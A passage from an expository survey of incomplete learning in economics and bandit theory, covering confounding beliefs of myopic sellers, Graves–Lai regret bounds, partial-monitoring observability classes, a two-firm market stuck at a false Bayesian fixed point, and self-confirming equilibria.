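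Similar traps appear without Bayesian beliefs. Many controllers estimate a parameter, act as if the estimate were certain, and re-estimate after each observation. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimates under this routine can converge with positive probability to a wrong value at which the chosen action is uninformative. Small disturbances to the actions help the controller escape, but similar fluctuations in the unknown parameter do not, unless the parameter drifts away from the trap fast enough. They also show that discarding old data at suitable times can keep a controller out of the trap without deliberate experiments.

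### Patient sellers

These failures can occur without myopia, though myopia makes them easier to produce. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, analysed a seller with two possible linear demand curves, a continuous choice of prices and a positive discount factor. Harrison and colleagues report that he did not solve for the optimal policy in general, but showed that for some demand curves it leads to incomplete learning with positive probability.

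A small price change near the optimum costs the seller almost nothing, but it also provides almost no information. In the linear example, a seller at q = 2/3 who charges 1 + ε gives up 0.5ε² in expected revenue. The two models' sale probabilities then differ by 0.6ε, so the customer's decision moves the belief up or down by about 0.27ε. Using the updated belief raises expected revenue from each later customer by about 0.013ε². Cost and benefit both scale with ε², so a smaller experiment does not improve the ratio of benefit to cost. If the seller uses the updated belief but learns nothing afterwards, the experiment is profitable only when δ exceeds about 0.975. A seller who expects to keep learning would accept it at a lower δ.

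*Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) extends the result to any finite number of candidate parameters and explains why beliefs drift towards such traps. Near a confounding belief, the seller's price is nearly uninformative, so the belief moves in steps proportional to its distance from the trap. In the linear pricing example, each customer multiplies that distance by about 1.16 or 0.84, with roughly equal chances. The two moves are the same size, so the expected distance stays the same from one customer to the next. But one move of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.974, so over many customers the distance shrinks towards zero.

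Loertscher and McLennan prove that the trap persists for sufficiently small positive discount factors, but in McLennan's example, a very patient seller's optimal price jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other. They also argue that uninformative actions are unlikely to exist by chance unless each observation has only two possible outcomes, such as sale or no sale. Two outcomes require the models to agree on only one probability, and curves often cross, whereas three outcomes require them to agree on two probabilities at the same price.

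Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, study a Bayesian who controls a process with unknown parameters over an infinite horizon. They prove under general conditions that beliefs converge, but whether they converge to the truth under the optimal policy depends on the problem. Wieland, in *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, sets out three properties that any limit must have in a linear version of this problem. Further data leave the belief unchanged, the agent correctly predicts the average outcome of the action it takes, and that action is optimal given the belief. The stuck seller meets all three. It expects half its customers to buy, and half of them do, so comparing its forecasts with its sales would reveal no error.

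Wieland computed optimal policies numerically for an agent with two unknown regression coefficients. The optimal policy experimented substantially over a wide range of beliefs and very rarely led to lasting errors, while the myopic policy often did. Prescott had earlier found little difference between the two policies when only the slope was unknown, except under very high uncertainty.

Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove that some policies arbitrarily close to optimal always learn every identified parameter. In the two-action case, for example, an agent with δ = 0.9 can play A for 100 rounds and then try B once. The discounted loss is at most 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, less than 0.00001. But other policies equally close to optimal behave very differently in the long run, because discounting makes losses in the distant future count for almost nothing. Knowing that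 an agent performs almost optimally therefore tells us little about whether it will learn the truth.

### When ambiguity costs something

Ignorance doesn't always reduce the learner's payoff. If B yields 0.2, the agent who never tries it loses nothing. Researchers measure the loss without discounting by using regret, the amount by which a learner's expected total payoff over T rounds falls short of what the best action would have earned.

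Graves and Lai identified in 1997 which ambiguities make a learner continue to lose payoff. *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) states their theorem for consistent algorithms, which choose each inferior action fewer than Tᵃ times on average over T rounds, for every a > 0 and large enough T, whichever parameter is true. *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* (2017) calls the relevant alternatives to the true parameter θ "confusing" parameters. A confusing parameter λ gives the same payoff distribution as θ at θ's optimal action but has a different optimal action.

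A learner who always takes θ's optimal action would never notice if λ were true instead. A consistent learner must avoid that mistake, so even when θ is true it has to take inferior actions often enough to rule out λ. It needs an error probability of roughly 1/T, because a mistake under λ could cost an amount proportional to T. This means accumulating about ln T of log-likelihood evidence. Each trial of action a supplies KL(a) on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its payoff distributions under θ and λ. For large T, regret is therefore at least C ln T, where C is the solution to

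minimise Σ ζ(a)Δ(a) subject to Σ ζ(a)KL(a) ≥ 1 for every confusing λ.

Here Δ(a) is the payoff lost by taking a instead of the best action, and ζ(a) ln T is the number of times the learner takes a. The minimisation finds the mix of trials that loses the least payoff while ruling out every confusing alternative.

Suppose A pays a known 0.5, and B's payoff has normal noise of variance one around a mean of either 0.2 or 0.8. If the true mean is 0.2, the value 0.8 is confusing, because A pays 0.5 under either value. The divergence at B is 0.6²/2 = 0.18, so over T rounds the learner must try B about 5.6 ln T times and loses about 1.7 ln T in total. For 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 51 trials and a loss of 15. If B's mean could be any number, the learner would also have to rule out means just above 0.5, which are harder to tell from 0.2. The loss would rise to about 6.7 ln T, or 61.

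If the true mean is 0.8, the best action is B, and playing B distinguishes 0.8 from 0.2. There is then no confusing alternative, so the bound is zero and the learner's total regret can stay below a constant. This constant need not be small. *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* (2014) gives examples with unit-variance noise in which the parameter is either θ or −θ, and every algorithm eventually has regret of at least 1/(8θ) (12.5 when θ = 0.01) under one of the two values.

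The pricing example has no confusing alternatives either. At a price of 0.78, the best under model 0, model 0 predicts that 70% of customers will buy and model 1 predicts 57%. At 1.33, the best under model 1, the predictions are 20% and 40%. So whichever model is true, charging its best price supplies evidence for it. The simple remedies of Harrison and colleagues can therefore keep the loss bounded, which shows that the myopic seller's endless loss comes from its policy rather than from the problem itself.

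More specifically, it comes from averaging, because a price of 1 is optimal under a two-to-one mixture of the models but not under either model alone. A seller who always charged the best price for whichever model seemed more likely would choose 0.78 or 1.33 and would soon learn which model is right. *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* shows that the Graves–Lai bound can be attained in the bandits it studies, but only with a suitable algorithm.

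*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows when a learner can succeed without deliberate exploration by always taking the action that looks best on the data so far. This greedy learner succeeds, in the sense that its average regret per round goes to zero, when the problem is self-identifiable, meaning that knowing the exact mean payoff of any inferior action is enough to show that it is inferior. It fails otherwise. When the condition holds, almost any algorithm that takes some account of information also succeeds, so the success has little to do with being greedy.

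In the noisy two-action case, this reverses which value of B's mean is easier for the learner. If B's mean is 0.2, greedy learning works, because a learner who keeps playing B will find out that it is worse than A. If B's mean is 0.8, greedy learning can fail, because A's payoff of 0.5 does not show that A is inferior. A consistent learner accepts the loss of 1.7 ln T when B is worse to guard against the case in which B is better. A greedy learner avoids that loss but risks losing 0.3 per round forever.

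*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) extends the structured-bandit bound to problems with several optimal actions. In these problems, a confusing alternative must match the true model at all of those actions and make none of them optimal. The reasoning behind the bound is unchanged.

### Learning without seeing the payoffs

In a bandit problem, the learner sees the payoff of the action it takes. Partial monitoring drops this assumption. Each round has a hidden outcome x, and the learner's action a incurs a loss L(a, x) and produces a signal Φ(a, x). The learner knows the functions L and Φ in advance but sees only the signal. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that bandits with finitely many possible losses are a special case, in which the signal is the loss itself.

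Suppose a buyer must accept or reject one crate of fruit a day. Accepting a rotten crate costs 1, rejecting a sound one costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. The buyer resells the crates unopened and never hears about their condition or the money lost. Let m be the average number of crates the buyer accepts over T days. Because the buyer gets no information about the crates' condition, m cannot depend on it. The buyer's expected regret is m if every crate is rotten and T − m if every crate is sound, and at least one of these is T/2 or more. Learning is hopeless in this game because no action reveals whether the crates are rotten or sound.

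What the learner needs is a way to estimate the difference between two actions' losses. A pair of actions a and b is globally observable if some function w of actions and signals satisfies

Σ w(c, Φ(c, x)) = L(a, x) − L(b, x) for every outcome x,

where the sum runs over all actions c. If such a function exists, the learner can randomise over its actions and weight the signals it sees to get an unbiased estimate of the difference. The pair is locally observable if the learner can choose w to be zero for every action other than a and b, so that the two actions' own signals are enough.

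*Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (2024) applies these definitions to neighbouring actions, meaning roughly that one becomes optimal where the other stops being optimal as the mix of outcomes changes. A game is globally or locally observable if all its neighbouring pairs are. (Games with duplicate actions, or with actions that are optimal only at such boundaries, need a slightly different definition.)

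Now suppose the buyer opens every crate it accepts. Setting w to −1 for an accepted sound crate, +1 for an accepted rotten one and 0 for every rejection gives the difference between the losses from accepting and rejecting. The game is locally observable, although rejecting still reveals nothing. Suppose instead that the buyer never opens crates but can send one to a laboratory, which destroys it, for a loss of 1. Setting w to −1 when the laboratory reports a sound crate, +1 when it reports a rotten one and 0 otherwise gives the same difference. The game is then globally but not locally observable.

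*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the proof that every finite game falls into one of four classes according to its minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee. The table uses the class names from *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023).

| Version of the crate game | Class | Growth of regret | Order of magnitude at T = 1,000,000 |
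|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a rotten crate costs nothing, so accepting is always best | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| The buyer opens the crates it accepts | Easy: locally observable | √T, up to logarithmic factors | 1,000 |
| Only the laboratory reveals a crate's condition | Hard: globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Nothing reveals a crate's condition | Hopeless: not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

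The gap between √T and T^(2/3) comes from how much regret the learner incurs to get information. With the laboratory, n tests add about n to the regret and leave an error of order 1/√n in the estimated loss difference. That error can add up to T/√n over all T days. The sum n + T/√n is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. A buyer who opens accepted crates loses less per test when the decision is close. If accepting is worse than rejecting by a small amount g per day, each test adds only g to the regret. About 1/g² tests are enough to detect the difference, for a total regret of 1/g, while ignoring the difference gives regret of gT. The two are equal at g = 1/√T, where each is √T. In locally observable games, the regret incurred to get information is at most proportional to the remaining estimation error, which is how *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential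 Decision-Making* (2023) explains the general distinction.

These rates are consistent with the logarithmic and bounded regret of the Graves–Lai theory. That theory holds the true parameter fixed as T grows, whereas minimax regret allows the worst case to change with T. For every T, a gap of 1/√T is too small to detect within T rounds without high regret.

Later work has extended the classification without overturning it. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) reports the same observability classes and, up to logarithmic factors, the same rates for games whose losses are linear in an unknown vector that may change every round. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) studies learners who also receive side information. Their central task is still to infer differences between losses.

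Observability and identifiability are therefore different properties. Suppose a driver can choose between two routes that share their first segment, and sees only the total delay. Segment delays of (3, 2, 4) and (4, 1, 3) both predict 5 minutes on the first route, which uses segments one and two, and 7 minutes on the second, which uses segments one and three. The driver can never identify the individual delays, but can tell from the totals which route is faster, so the game is locally observable and the driver doesn't need the individual delays to choose well. Conversely, if crates are rotten at a fixed rate, laboratory tests make that rate globally identifiable for the crate buyer, who still faces the T^(2/3) regret of a hard game because every test uses up a crate.

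## Players learning a shared payoff parameter

When several players learn together, each one's choices affect what the others can learn. If two firms sell in the same market, the price depends on their total output, so neither firm alone determines how much can be learned about demand from the next price. Wu and colleagues, whose investment game appeared in the first section, developed a general model of this situation over several versions, the fullest of which is in *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022).

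### The model

A finite set of players repeatedly plays a game whose true payoff parameter s* belongs to a finite set S. At the start of each round, a public platform announces a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each candidate s in S. The initial belief gives every candidate a positive probability. The players choose a strategy profile q and receive random payoffs y, drawn from the true distribution φ^{s*}(y|q). The platform records both q and y and updates its belief by Bayes's rule, either after each round or after several rounds, using all the new data together.

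The players then adjust their strategies. In the simplest version, each player computes its average payoffs under b and plays a best response to what the others did last. The players can all do this at once, take turns, or move only part of the way towards their best responses. The 2022 version also allows gradient rules, in which players move in the direction that raises their expected payoff. In *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2020), players instead move towards an equilibrium for the current belief. Under all these rules, players care only about expected payoffs and never choose an action for the information it will produce.

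The platform often needs less data than described above. In a market, total output and the price are enough. In a road network, it needs only the number of cars and the travel time on each road.

What the platform can learn in a round depends on the set

S*(q) = { s in S : KL(φ^{s*}(·|q) ‖ φˢ(·|q)) = 0 }.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, so S*(q) contains exactly the candidates that are payoff-equivalent to the truth at q. It always contains s*, and the other members can change with q. Payoff-equivalent candidates must give the same distribution of payoffs, not just the same average. In the 2020 version of the investment game, for example, the variance of the return is 3, 5 or 10 depending on the parameter, so players can learn from the spread of the returns as well as their average.

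### Where beliefs and strategies settle

The main theorem states that, with probability 1, the belief and the strategies converge to a fixed point (b̄, q̄) with two properties:

- Every candidate to which b̄ gives positive probability belongs to S*(q̄).
- The profile q̄ is an equilibrium of the game in which each player's payoff is its average under b̄.

At a fixed point the platform therefore forecasts the players' payoffs correctly, and no player expects to gain by changing its strategy.

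The theorem's main assumption is that if the platform froze its belief at any value, the players' adjustment rule would lead them from any starting point to an equilibrium for that belief. Without this assumption, play could fail to settle even if everyone knew the payoffs. The assumption holds, for example, for simultaneous best responses in two-firm quantity competition and for players who take turns in a potential game, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its strategy. The 2022 version also requires the adjustment rule to satisfy a continuity condition (upper hemicontinuity) and, if a belief has several equilibria, requires them to be isolated from one another.

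The proof first shows that beliefs converge. Take a false candidate s and consider its odds against the truth, b(s)/b(s*). Each new observation multiplies these odds by φˢ(y|q)/φ^{s*}(y|q). Under the true distribution, the average of this factor is

∫ [φˢ(y|q)/φ^{s*}(y|q)] φ^{s*}(y|q) dy = ∫ φˢ(y|q) dy = 1.

The odds therefore stay the same on average, whatever the players do, which makes them a martingale. A martingale that never goes below zero converges with probability 1. The odds can still fall to zero on almost every path, because rare paths with very high odds keep the average up. The logarithm of b(s*) also converges, because on average it never falls and it cannot exceed zero. Together these facts imply that the whole belief converges.

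If the platform had announced the limiting belief b̄ in every round after K, play would, by assumption, have reached an equilibrium for b̄. When K is large, the actual beliefs after round K are all close to b̄, so actual play stays close to this hypothetical play over any fixed number of rounds. Actual play therefore approaches an equilibrium for b̄ too.

Once strategies have nearly settled, the payoffs come from nearly the same distribution in every round, and the law of large numbers applies. For any candidate s outside S*(q̄),

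(1/k) log bₖ(s) → −KL(φ^{s*}(·|q̄) ‖ φˢ(·|q̄)),

where bₖ is the belief in round k. The platform's belief in s therefore shrinks exponentially. If the truth can produce payoffs at q̄ that s rules out, one such payoff eliminates s, and this happens after finitely many rounds.

The surviving candidates may still be wrong about payoffs at other profiles. Wu and colleagues prove that every fixed point has the true belief if and only if, at every equilibrium for every belief other than certainty in s*, payoffs can distinguish s* from at least one candidate that has positive probability under that belief. Payoffs that reveal s* at the true equilibrium are not enough, because players who hold a false belief may never reach it.

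### A market with two demand curves

Two firms with no production costs choose outputs q₁ and q₂. The price is α − β(q₁ + q₂) plus noise. The true value of (α, β) is (2, 1), and the only other candidate is (4, 3). At a total output of Q, the average price is 2 − Q under the first and 4 − 3Q under the second. These are equal only at Q = 1, where both are 1.

Let p be the platform's belief in (2, 1). The expected intercept is then 4 − 2p and the expected slope is 3 − 2p. Firm 1 chooses q₁ to maximise

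q₁[(4 − 2p) − (3 − 2p)(q₁ + q₂)],

and firm 2 faces the same problem. In equilibrium, each firm produces (4 − 2p)/(3(3 − 2p)).

| Belief in (2, 1) | Output per firm | Total output | Average price under (2, 1) | Average price under (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 10/9 | 4/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

There are exactly two fixed points. In the first, the platform holds the true belief and each firm produces 2/3. In the second, the platform holds a 50/50 belief and each firm produces 1/2. The firms then expect an average price of 1 and receive it, so the platform has no reason to change its belief and the firms have no reason to change their outputs. This second fixed point is the game-theoretic counterpart of the single seller's confounding belief.

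At the false fixed point, each firm earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A firm that knew the true demand curve would maximize q₁(2 − q₁ − 0.5) by raising its output to 0.75, earning 0.5625, so (1/2, 1/2) is not an equilibrium of the true game. But if both firms knew the true curve, they would each produce 2/3, the price would fall to 2/3, and each would earn only 4/9. A monopolist facing the true demand curve would choose a total output of 1, so the firms' shared mistake gives them the profits of a cartel. It also leaves their customers worse off, because they buy less at a higher price.

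That benefit depends on which candidate is true. If demand were really (4, 3), the same fixed point would exist and each firm would still earn 0.5 there, but with full knowledge each would earn 16/27, or about 0.59.

The false fixed point does not require a precise coincidence in the demand curves. As p rises from 0 to 1, the equilibrium total rises continuously from 8/9 to 4/3, so it must pass through 1. In general, if two demand lines cross at a total between their own equilibrium totals, some mixed belief will lead the firms to produce that total. The false fixed point does depend on the noise having the same distribution under both candidates. If prices were more variable under (4, 3), the platform could tell the candidates apart at a total of 1 from the spread of the prices, and the false fixed point would disappear.

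### Harmless ignorance and unavoidable learning

The players can also end up playing correctly while still holding a wrong belief. In the zero-sum game from the section on local and global identifiability, the unknown threshold s (1, 3 or 5, where 3 is the true value) affects payoffs only when the players' actions are more than s apart. In Wu and colleagues' 2021 version, a belief could have a range of equilibria. The 2022 version adds ½(q₂ − 2)² to player 1's average payoff and subtracts it from player 2's, which gives each belief a single equilibrium.

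Player 1 always does best by choosing 0. If the platform still gives some probability to s = 1, player 2's equilibrium action is between 4/3 and 2. The actions are then more than 1 apart, so the platform learns from the payoffs that s is not 1. After that, play settles at (0, 2). Thresholds of 3 and 5 predict the same payoffs there, because the actions are only 2 apart. If the platform starts by giving 3 and 5 equal probability, and the players' actions are never more than 3 apart, it will never learn which is right. It will also mispredict what would happen if player 2 chose 4. But (0, 2) is the equilibrium for either threshold, so neither player loses anything.

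Wu and colleagues explain the difference from the market with a condition called local consistency. A fixed point q̄ is locally consistent if every candidate with positive probability is payoff-equivalent to the truth throughout some neighbourhood of q̄, not only at q̄. The players are then right about the effects of small deviations, so each player's strategy is a local maximum of its true payoff. If each player's payoff is also concave in its own strategy, a local maximum is a global one, and q̄ is an equilibrium of the true game. In the market, the payoffs are concave but local consistency fails because the two demand curves have different slopes where they cross.

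In the investment game, the return per unit invested reveals s at every profile, so S*(q) contains only the true value, and the players always learn it. If that value is 1, both players end up investing 1/3.

Players may also learn the truth because their incentives lead them to informative profiles. The 2020 version has a coordination game in which both players pay a penalty if the gap between their actions exceeds an unknown safe margin of 0, 0.5 or 1.5. One player wants a low action and the other a high one, so they widen the gap until the expected penalty from going further cancels the benefit. The resulting gap always exceeds the smallest margin that the platform considers possible. At that gap, the penalty would be larger under the smallest margin than under any of the others, so the data either eliminate the smallest margin or confirm it. The players therefore learn the true margin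 of 1.5 and settle on a gap of 1.75.

### Global and local stability

A fixed-point belief and its equilibria are globally stable if the dynamics reach them with probability 1 from every starting point. Wu and colleagues show that a globally stable fixed point exists if and only if all fixed points have the true belief. The investment game therefore has one, but the market does not. The zero-sum game doesn't have one either, because its final belief depends on the initial one, even though its players always end up playing the right strategies.

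Local stability is about small disturbances, such as an error in the platform's data or a player's mistake. A fixed point is locally stable if the dynamics end up near it with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided they start close enough. Wu and colleagues prove that local consistency and local invariance are together sufficient for local stability. Local invariance requires that, for beliefs close enough to b̄, the adjustment rule keep the strategies inside some neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

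Local consistency helps because the candidates with positive probability under b̄ all predict the same payoffs near q̄, so payoffs there never change their relative odds. Only the remaining candidates, which start with very little probability, can shift the belief. Their odds relative to the true parameter are nonnegative martingales that start near zero, so they are unlikely ever to become large. The true belief always satisfies local consistency, and Wu and colleagues show that every fixed point with the true belief is locally stable.

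Local consistency is a much stronger requirement when players choose among finitely many actions and can randomise. A small change in a mixed strategy can give every action a positive probability, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a strategy distinguishes the true parameter from every false candidate. Only the true belief can then be locally consistent. In their routing game, a fixed-point belief is accurate about the roads drivers use but can be wrong about the others.

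The market's false fixed point fails local consistency, but it may still be stable, because the theorem shows only that local consistency is sufficient for stability.

### Can the market settle on the false belief?

The theorems leave this question open, so the calculations in this subsection are the author's own. Suppose that the firms always play the equilibrium for the current belief and that the noise in the price is normal with standard deviation σ. Write the belief in the true candidate as p = 1/2 + x. The equilibrium total is then

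1 + x/(3(1 − x)),

or about 1 + x/3 when x is small. Because the slopes of the two demand curves differ by 2, their predicted prices differ by about 2x/3. A single price therefore changes the log odds between the candidates by about (2x/3)(z/σ), where z is a standard normal variable, plus a much smaller term of order x² that favours the truth. Near 50/50, a change in the log odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, so

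new x ≈ x(1 + z/(6σ)).

As with the single seller near an uninformative price, this factor averages 1, but the long-run distance from 50/50 depends on the average of the logarithm of |1 + z/(6σ)|. When σ is large, this average is about −1/(72σ²). Numerically, it is negative whenever σ is above roughly 0.107. The distance then shrinks towards zero, and the probability that play converges to the false fixed point can be made as close to 1 as desired by starting close enough to it. The false fixed point is therefore locally stable even though it is not locally consistent.

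If σ is below 0.107, the average logarithm is positive and the false fixed point repels nearby beliefs. Each price is then so informative that the belief jumps far from 50/50 before it can settle there.

The martingale property also gives a bound for play that starts further away. The odds against the truth, (1 − p)/p, never rise on average. In the end they must be 0, if the platform learns the truth, or 1, if it gets stuck at 50/50. So the probability of getting stuck is at most the initial odds:

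| Initial belief in the true candidate | Greatest possible probability of getting stuck |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 96% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 11% |

The bound is uninformative for a belief that starts below 1/2. Such a belief can reach the truth only by jumping past 1/2 in a single update. With a noise variance of 0.5 (σ ≈ 0.71), these jumps are so rare that the belief is almost certain to get stuck, and the probabilities in the table are close to exact.

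This helps to explain two simulations by Wu and colleagues. The platform began with a belief of only 0.1 in the truth, and the firms played the equilibrium for the current belief from the second round on. One run converged to the truth and the other to the false fixed point. The successful run is less surprising given the starting outputs, which were 0.25 each. At a total output of 0.5, the candidates predict prices of 1.5 and 2.5, so the first round was much more informative than an equilibrium would have been. If the noise had a variance of 0.5, as the notation suggests, the first price had about a 20% chance of raising the belief above 1/2. Some of those runs would later fall back to 1/2, so the chance of learning the truth was around 9%, nearly all of it due to the arbitrary starting outputs.

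According to the 2022 version, beliefs may leave the neighbourhood of a fixed point that is not locally consistent after a small disturbance. This is consistent with the calculation, in which a belief that starts at 0.51 reaches the truth about 4% of the time. But this probability goes to zero as the starting belief approaches 0.5, which is all that local stability requires. The journal version, *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief-Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (*Mathematics of Operations Research*, 2025), also describes its conditions for local stability as sufficient. The calculation therefore contradicts the inference that a fixed point is fragile if it fails local consistency, but it does not contradict any of the theorems.

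If the firms play simultaneous best responses and the noise is large, the result is the same to leading order, because outputs adjust much faster than the belief changes. The result can differ if the platform updates only once every n rounds while the firms keep playing the equilibrium for the last announced belief. Averaging n prices reduces the effective noise to σ/√n. With a variance of 0.5, the effective noise falls below 0.107 once n reaches about 44, and the platform would then escape the trap.

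### No shared platform, or deliberate experiments

Competing firms may not have a platform that tells them all what to believe. In this market, independent beliefs make it easier for all the firms to be stuck at once. Suppose both firms see the total output and the price but start with different priors. If firm 1 gives the truth a probability of 1/4 and firm 2 gives it 2/3, their equilibrium outputs are 0.4 and 0.6. The total is again 1, so neither firm learns anything from the price and they continue to disagree. Other pairs of beliefs have the same effect, one for each degree of initial disagreement. With a shared platform, there is only one such false fixed point.

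The finite list of candidates has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues extend their convergence results to platforms that choose a single best estimate from a continuous range of parameters. In the market, suppose (α, β) can be any pair of positive numbers. For every total output Q between 0 and 2, the estimate α = 3(2 − Q), β = 2(2 − Q)/Q predicts the true average price at Q and makes Q the equilibrium total. At Q = 1 this gives (3, 2), the average of the two original candidates. The firms could now remain at any estimate on a curve that contains only one true point.

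The result depends more on the lack of deliberate experiments. Wu and colleagues note that when payoffs are concave, random variation in strategies near a fixed point is enough to find an equilibrium of the true game, because it rules out every candidate parameter whose payoffs near that point differ from the true ones. This is consistent with the local stability of the false fixed point, which concerns a single disturbance after which the firms return to exact equilibrium play, whereas continuing variation keeps producing evidence. Suppose total output keeps varying around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the platform sees the actual outputs, and the noise variance is 0.5. Each round then adds an average of 0.01 to the log odds in favour of the truth, so shifting the odds by a factor of 100 would take about 460 rounds.

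At the 50/50 belief, a firm in this market expects to earn 0.5 per round if nothing changes. If both firms learned the demand curve, it would expect to earn 4/9 or 16/27 with equal probability, an average of about 0.52. A patient firm might therefore think an experiment worthwhile, but it would rather have its rival pay for it, since the platform shares the results with both. Because actual demand is (2, 1), a successful experiment would reduce each firm's profit by about 0.06 in every later round.

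## Equilibria that rest on uncorrected beliefs

At the false fixed point of the two-firm market, both firms forecast the price correctly and neither expects to gain by changing its output. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a strategy profile in which each player best-responds to beliefs that match what that player observes but may be wrong about what the player doesn't observe. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defined the concept for games in which players move one after another. In these games, players can be wrong about each other's strategies as well as about the payoffs.

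### False beliefs about unreached moves

Suppose player 1 can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can share, which gives 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or spoil, which gives both players 0. Player 2 would share, but player 1 believes that player 2 would spoil, and so stops. Player 2 never gets to move, so player 1 never sees anything that contradicts this belief, however many times they play. Player 1 therefore gets 2 in every round instead of 3.

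The profile (stop, share) is self-confirming but is not a Nash equilibrium, because continuing is player 1's best response to sharing. However, the profile (stop, spoil) is a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome. Player 1 does best to stop if player 2 plans to spoil, and player 2's plan does not affect either player's payoff if player 1 stops. More generally, in any two-player game in which the players know their own payoffs and see the whole course of play, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. If we replace each player's strategy with what the other believes it to be, the course of play stays the same and the new profile is a Nash equilibrium.

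With three players this replacement can fail, because two of them may disagree about what the third would do. Fudenberg and Kreps devised the standard example. In a version with simple payoffs, two partners share a contract that pays each of them 1 per round. Partner 1 can take the contract to an arbitrator, and if partner 1 does not, partner 2 can. The arbitrator does not know who complained and must award the whole contract to one partner, who gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Each partner believes that the arbitrator would favour the other, so neither complains, and the arbitrator never makes the ruling that would prove one of them wrong.

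No Nash equilibrium produces this outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, both partners would know the true probability λ that the arbitrator favours partner 1. Partner 1 refrains from complaining only if 3λ ≤ 1, which requires λ ≤ 1/3, but partner 2 refrains only if 3(1 − λ) ≤ 1, which requires λ ≥ 2/3.

Levine and Fudenberg found two other ways in which self-confirming and Nash equilibria can differ. A player may think that several opponents' unobserved choices are correlated when the opponents choose independently. If many people take turns in the same role, they may also act differently from one another because they have had different experiences and hold different beliefs.

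### Conjectural and subjective equilibrium

In a conjectural equilibrium, which Battigalli defined in 1987, each player best-responds to a conjecture that fits some signal about the play. The signal can be the full course of play, only the player's own payoff, a market price, or nothing at all. Later definitions of self-confirming equilibrium also allow such signals, so the two concepts now differ mostly in name.

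Kalai and Lehrer introduced subjective equilibrium in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1993). In such an equilibrium, each player has a belief about how the environment responds to each of their own actions, and this belief must correctly predict what follows the actions they actually take. Players need no theory of their opponents, so a trader could be in one without knowing how many other traders there are.

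### Learning about Nature and opponents together

*Learning to play Bayesian games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) studies players who know neither their opponents' strategies nor the odds of the chance events that affect payoffs. In each round, Nature draws a vector θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ) from a distribution p, independently across rounds. Before acting, player i sees only θᵢ, player i's type, so nobody sees θ₀. The players act simultaneously, and player i earns uᵢ(a, θ), where a is the profile of actions. Players know their own payoff functions but not p, which takes the place of the payoff parameter.

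After the round, player i knows their own type and action and receives a signal yᵢ(a, θ). The signal may reveal everyone's actions, the player's own payoff, Nature's whole draw, or nothing.

Write μ̂ᵢ for player i's belief about Nature's draw and σ̂₋ᵢ for player i's conjecture about the other players' strategies. A profile σ is self-confirming if there are beliefs and conjectures that satisfy three conditions for every player i:

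1. Player i knows how often each of their own types occurs, so μ̂ᵢ(θᵢ) = p(θᵢ).
2. Every action that player i takes as type θᵢ maximises expected payoff given μ̂ᵢ and σ̂₋ᵢ.
3. For every such action and every possible signal y, player i assigns y its true probability:

Σ μ̂ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ|θᵢ) σ̂₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|θ₋ᵢ) = Σ p(θ₋ᵢ|θᵢ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|θ₋ᵢ).

Both sums run over the combinations of opponents' actions a₋ᵢ and unseen draws θ₋ᵢ that would produce the signal y.

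The third condition requires the true model and the player's model to be observationally equivalent, given how the player acts. It allows two kinds of error. The player can be wrong about the consequences of actions they don't take, because the condition applies only to those they do. A mistake about Nature can also cancel a mistake about the opponents, because the condition constrains only sums of products.

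Dekel and colleagues illustrate the first kind of error with a single player who chooses In or Out. Out always pays 0. The payoff from In depends on the player's type, Timid or Brave, and on whether Nature has chosen L or R:

| Payoff from In | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 1 | 2 |
| Timid | 2 | −1 |

All four combinations of type and state are equally likely, and the player sees only the payoff. When Brave, the player always chooses In, because it pays more than Out in either state, and learns from the payoffs that half of the Brave rounds have state R. When Timid, the player would earn 0.5 on average from In. But a player who believes that the state is always R in Timid rounds expects In to pay −1, so the player stays Out, gets the expected 0 and learns nothing about the state. Any belief that puts the probability of R in Timid rounds at 2/3 or more has the same effect.

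This trap arises only if the player thinks that the state depends on the type. If the player knows that the two are independent, what they learn in Brave rounds also applies to Timid ones, so they must assign R a probability of 1/2 in both and always choose In. With the same payoffs and signals, the player escapes the trap by assuming independence, much as Koopmans's economist identified the demand curve by assuming that rainfall did not affect demand.

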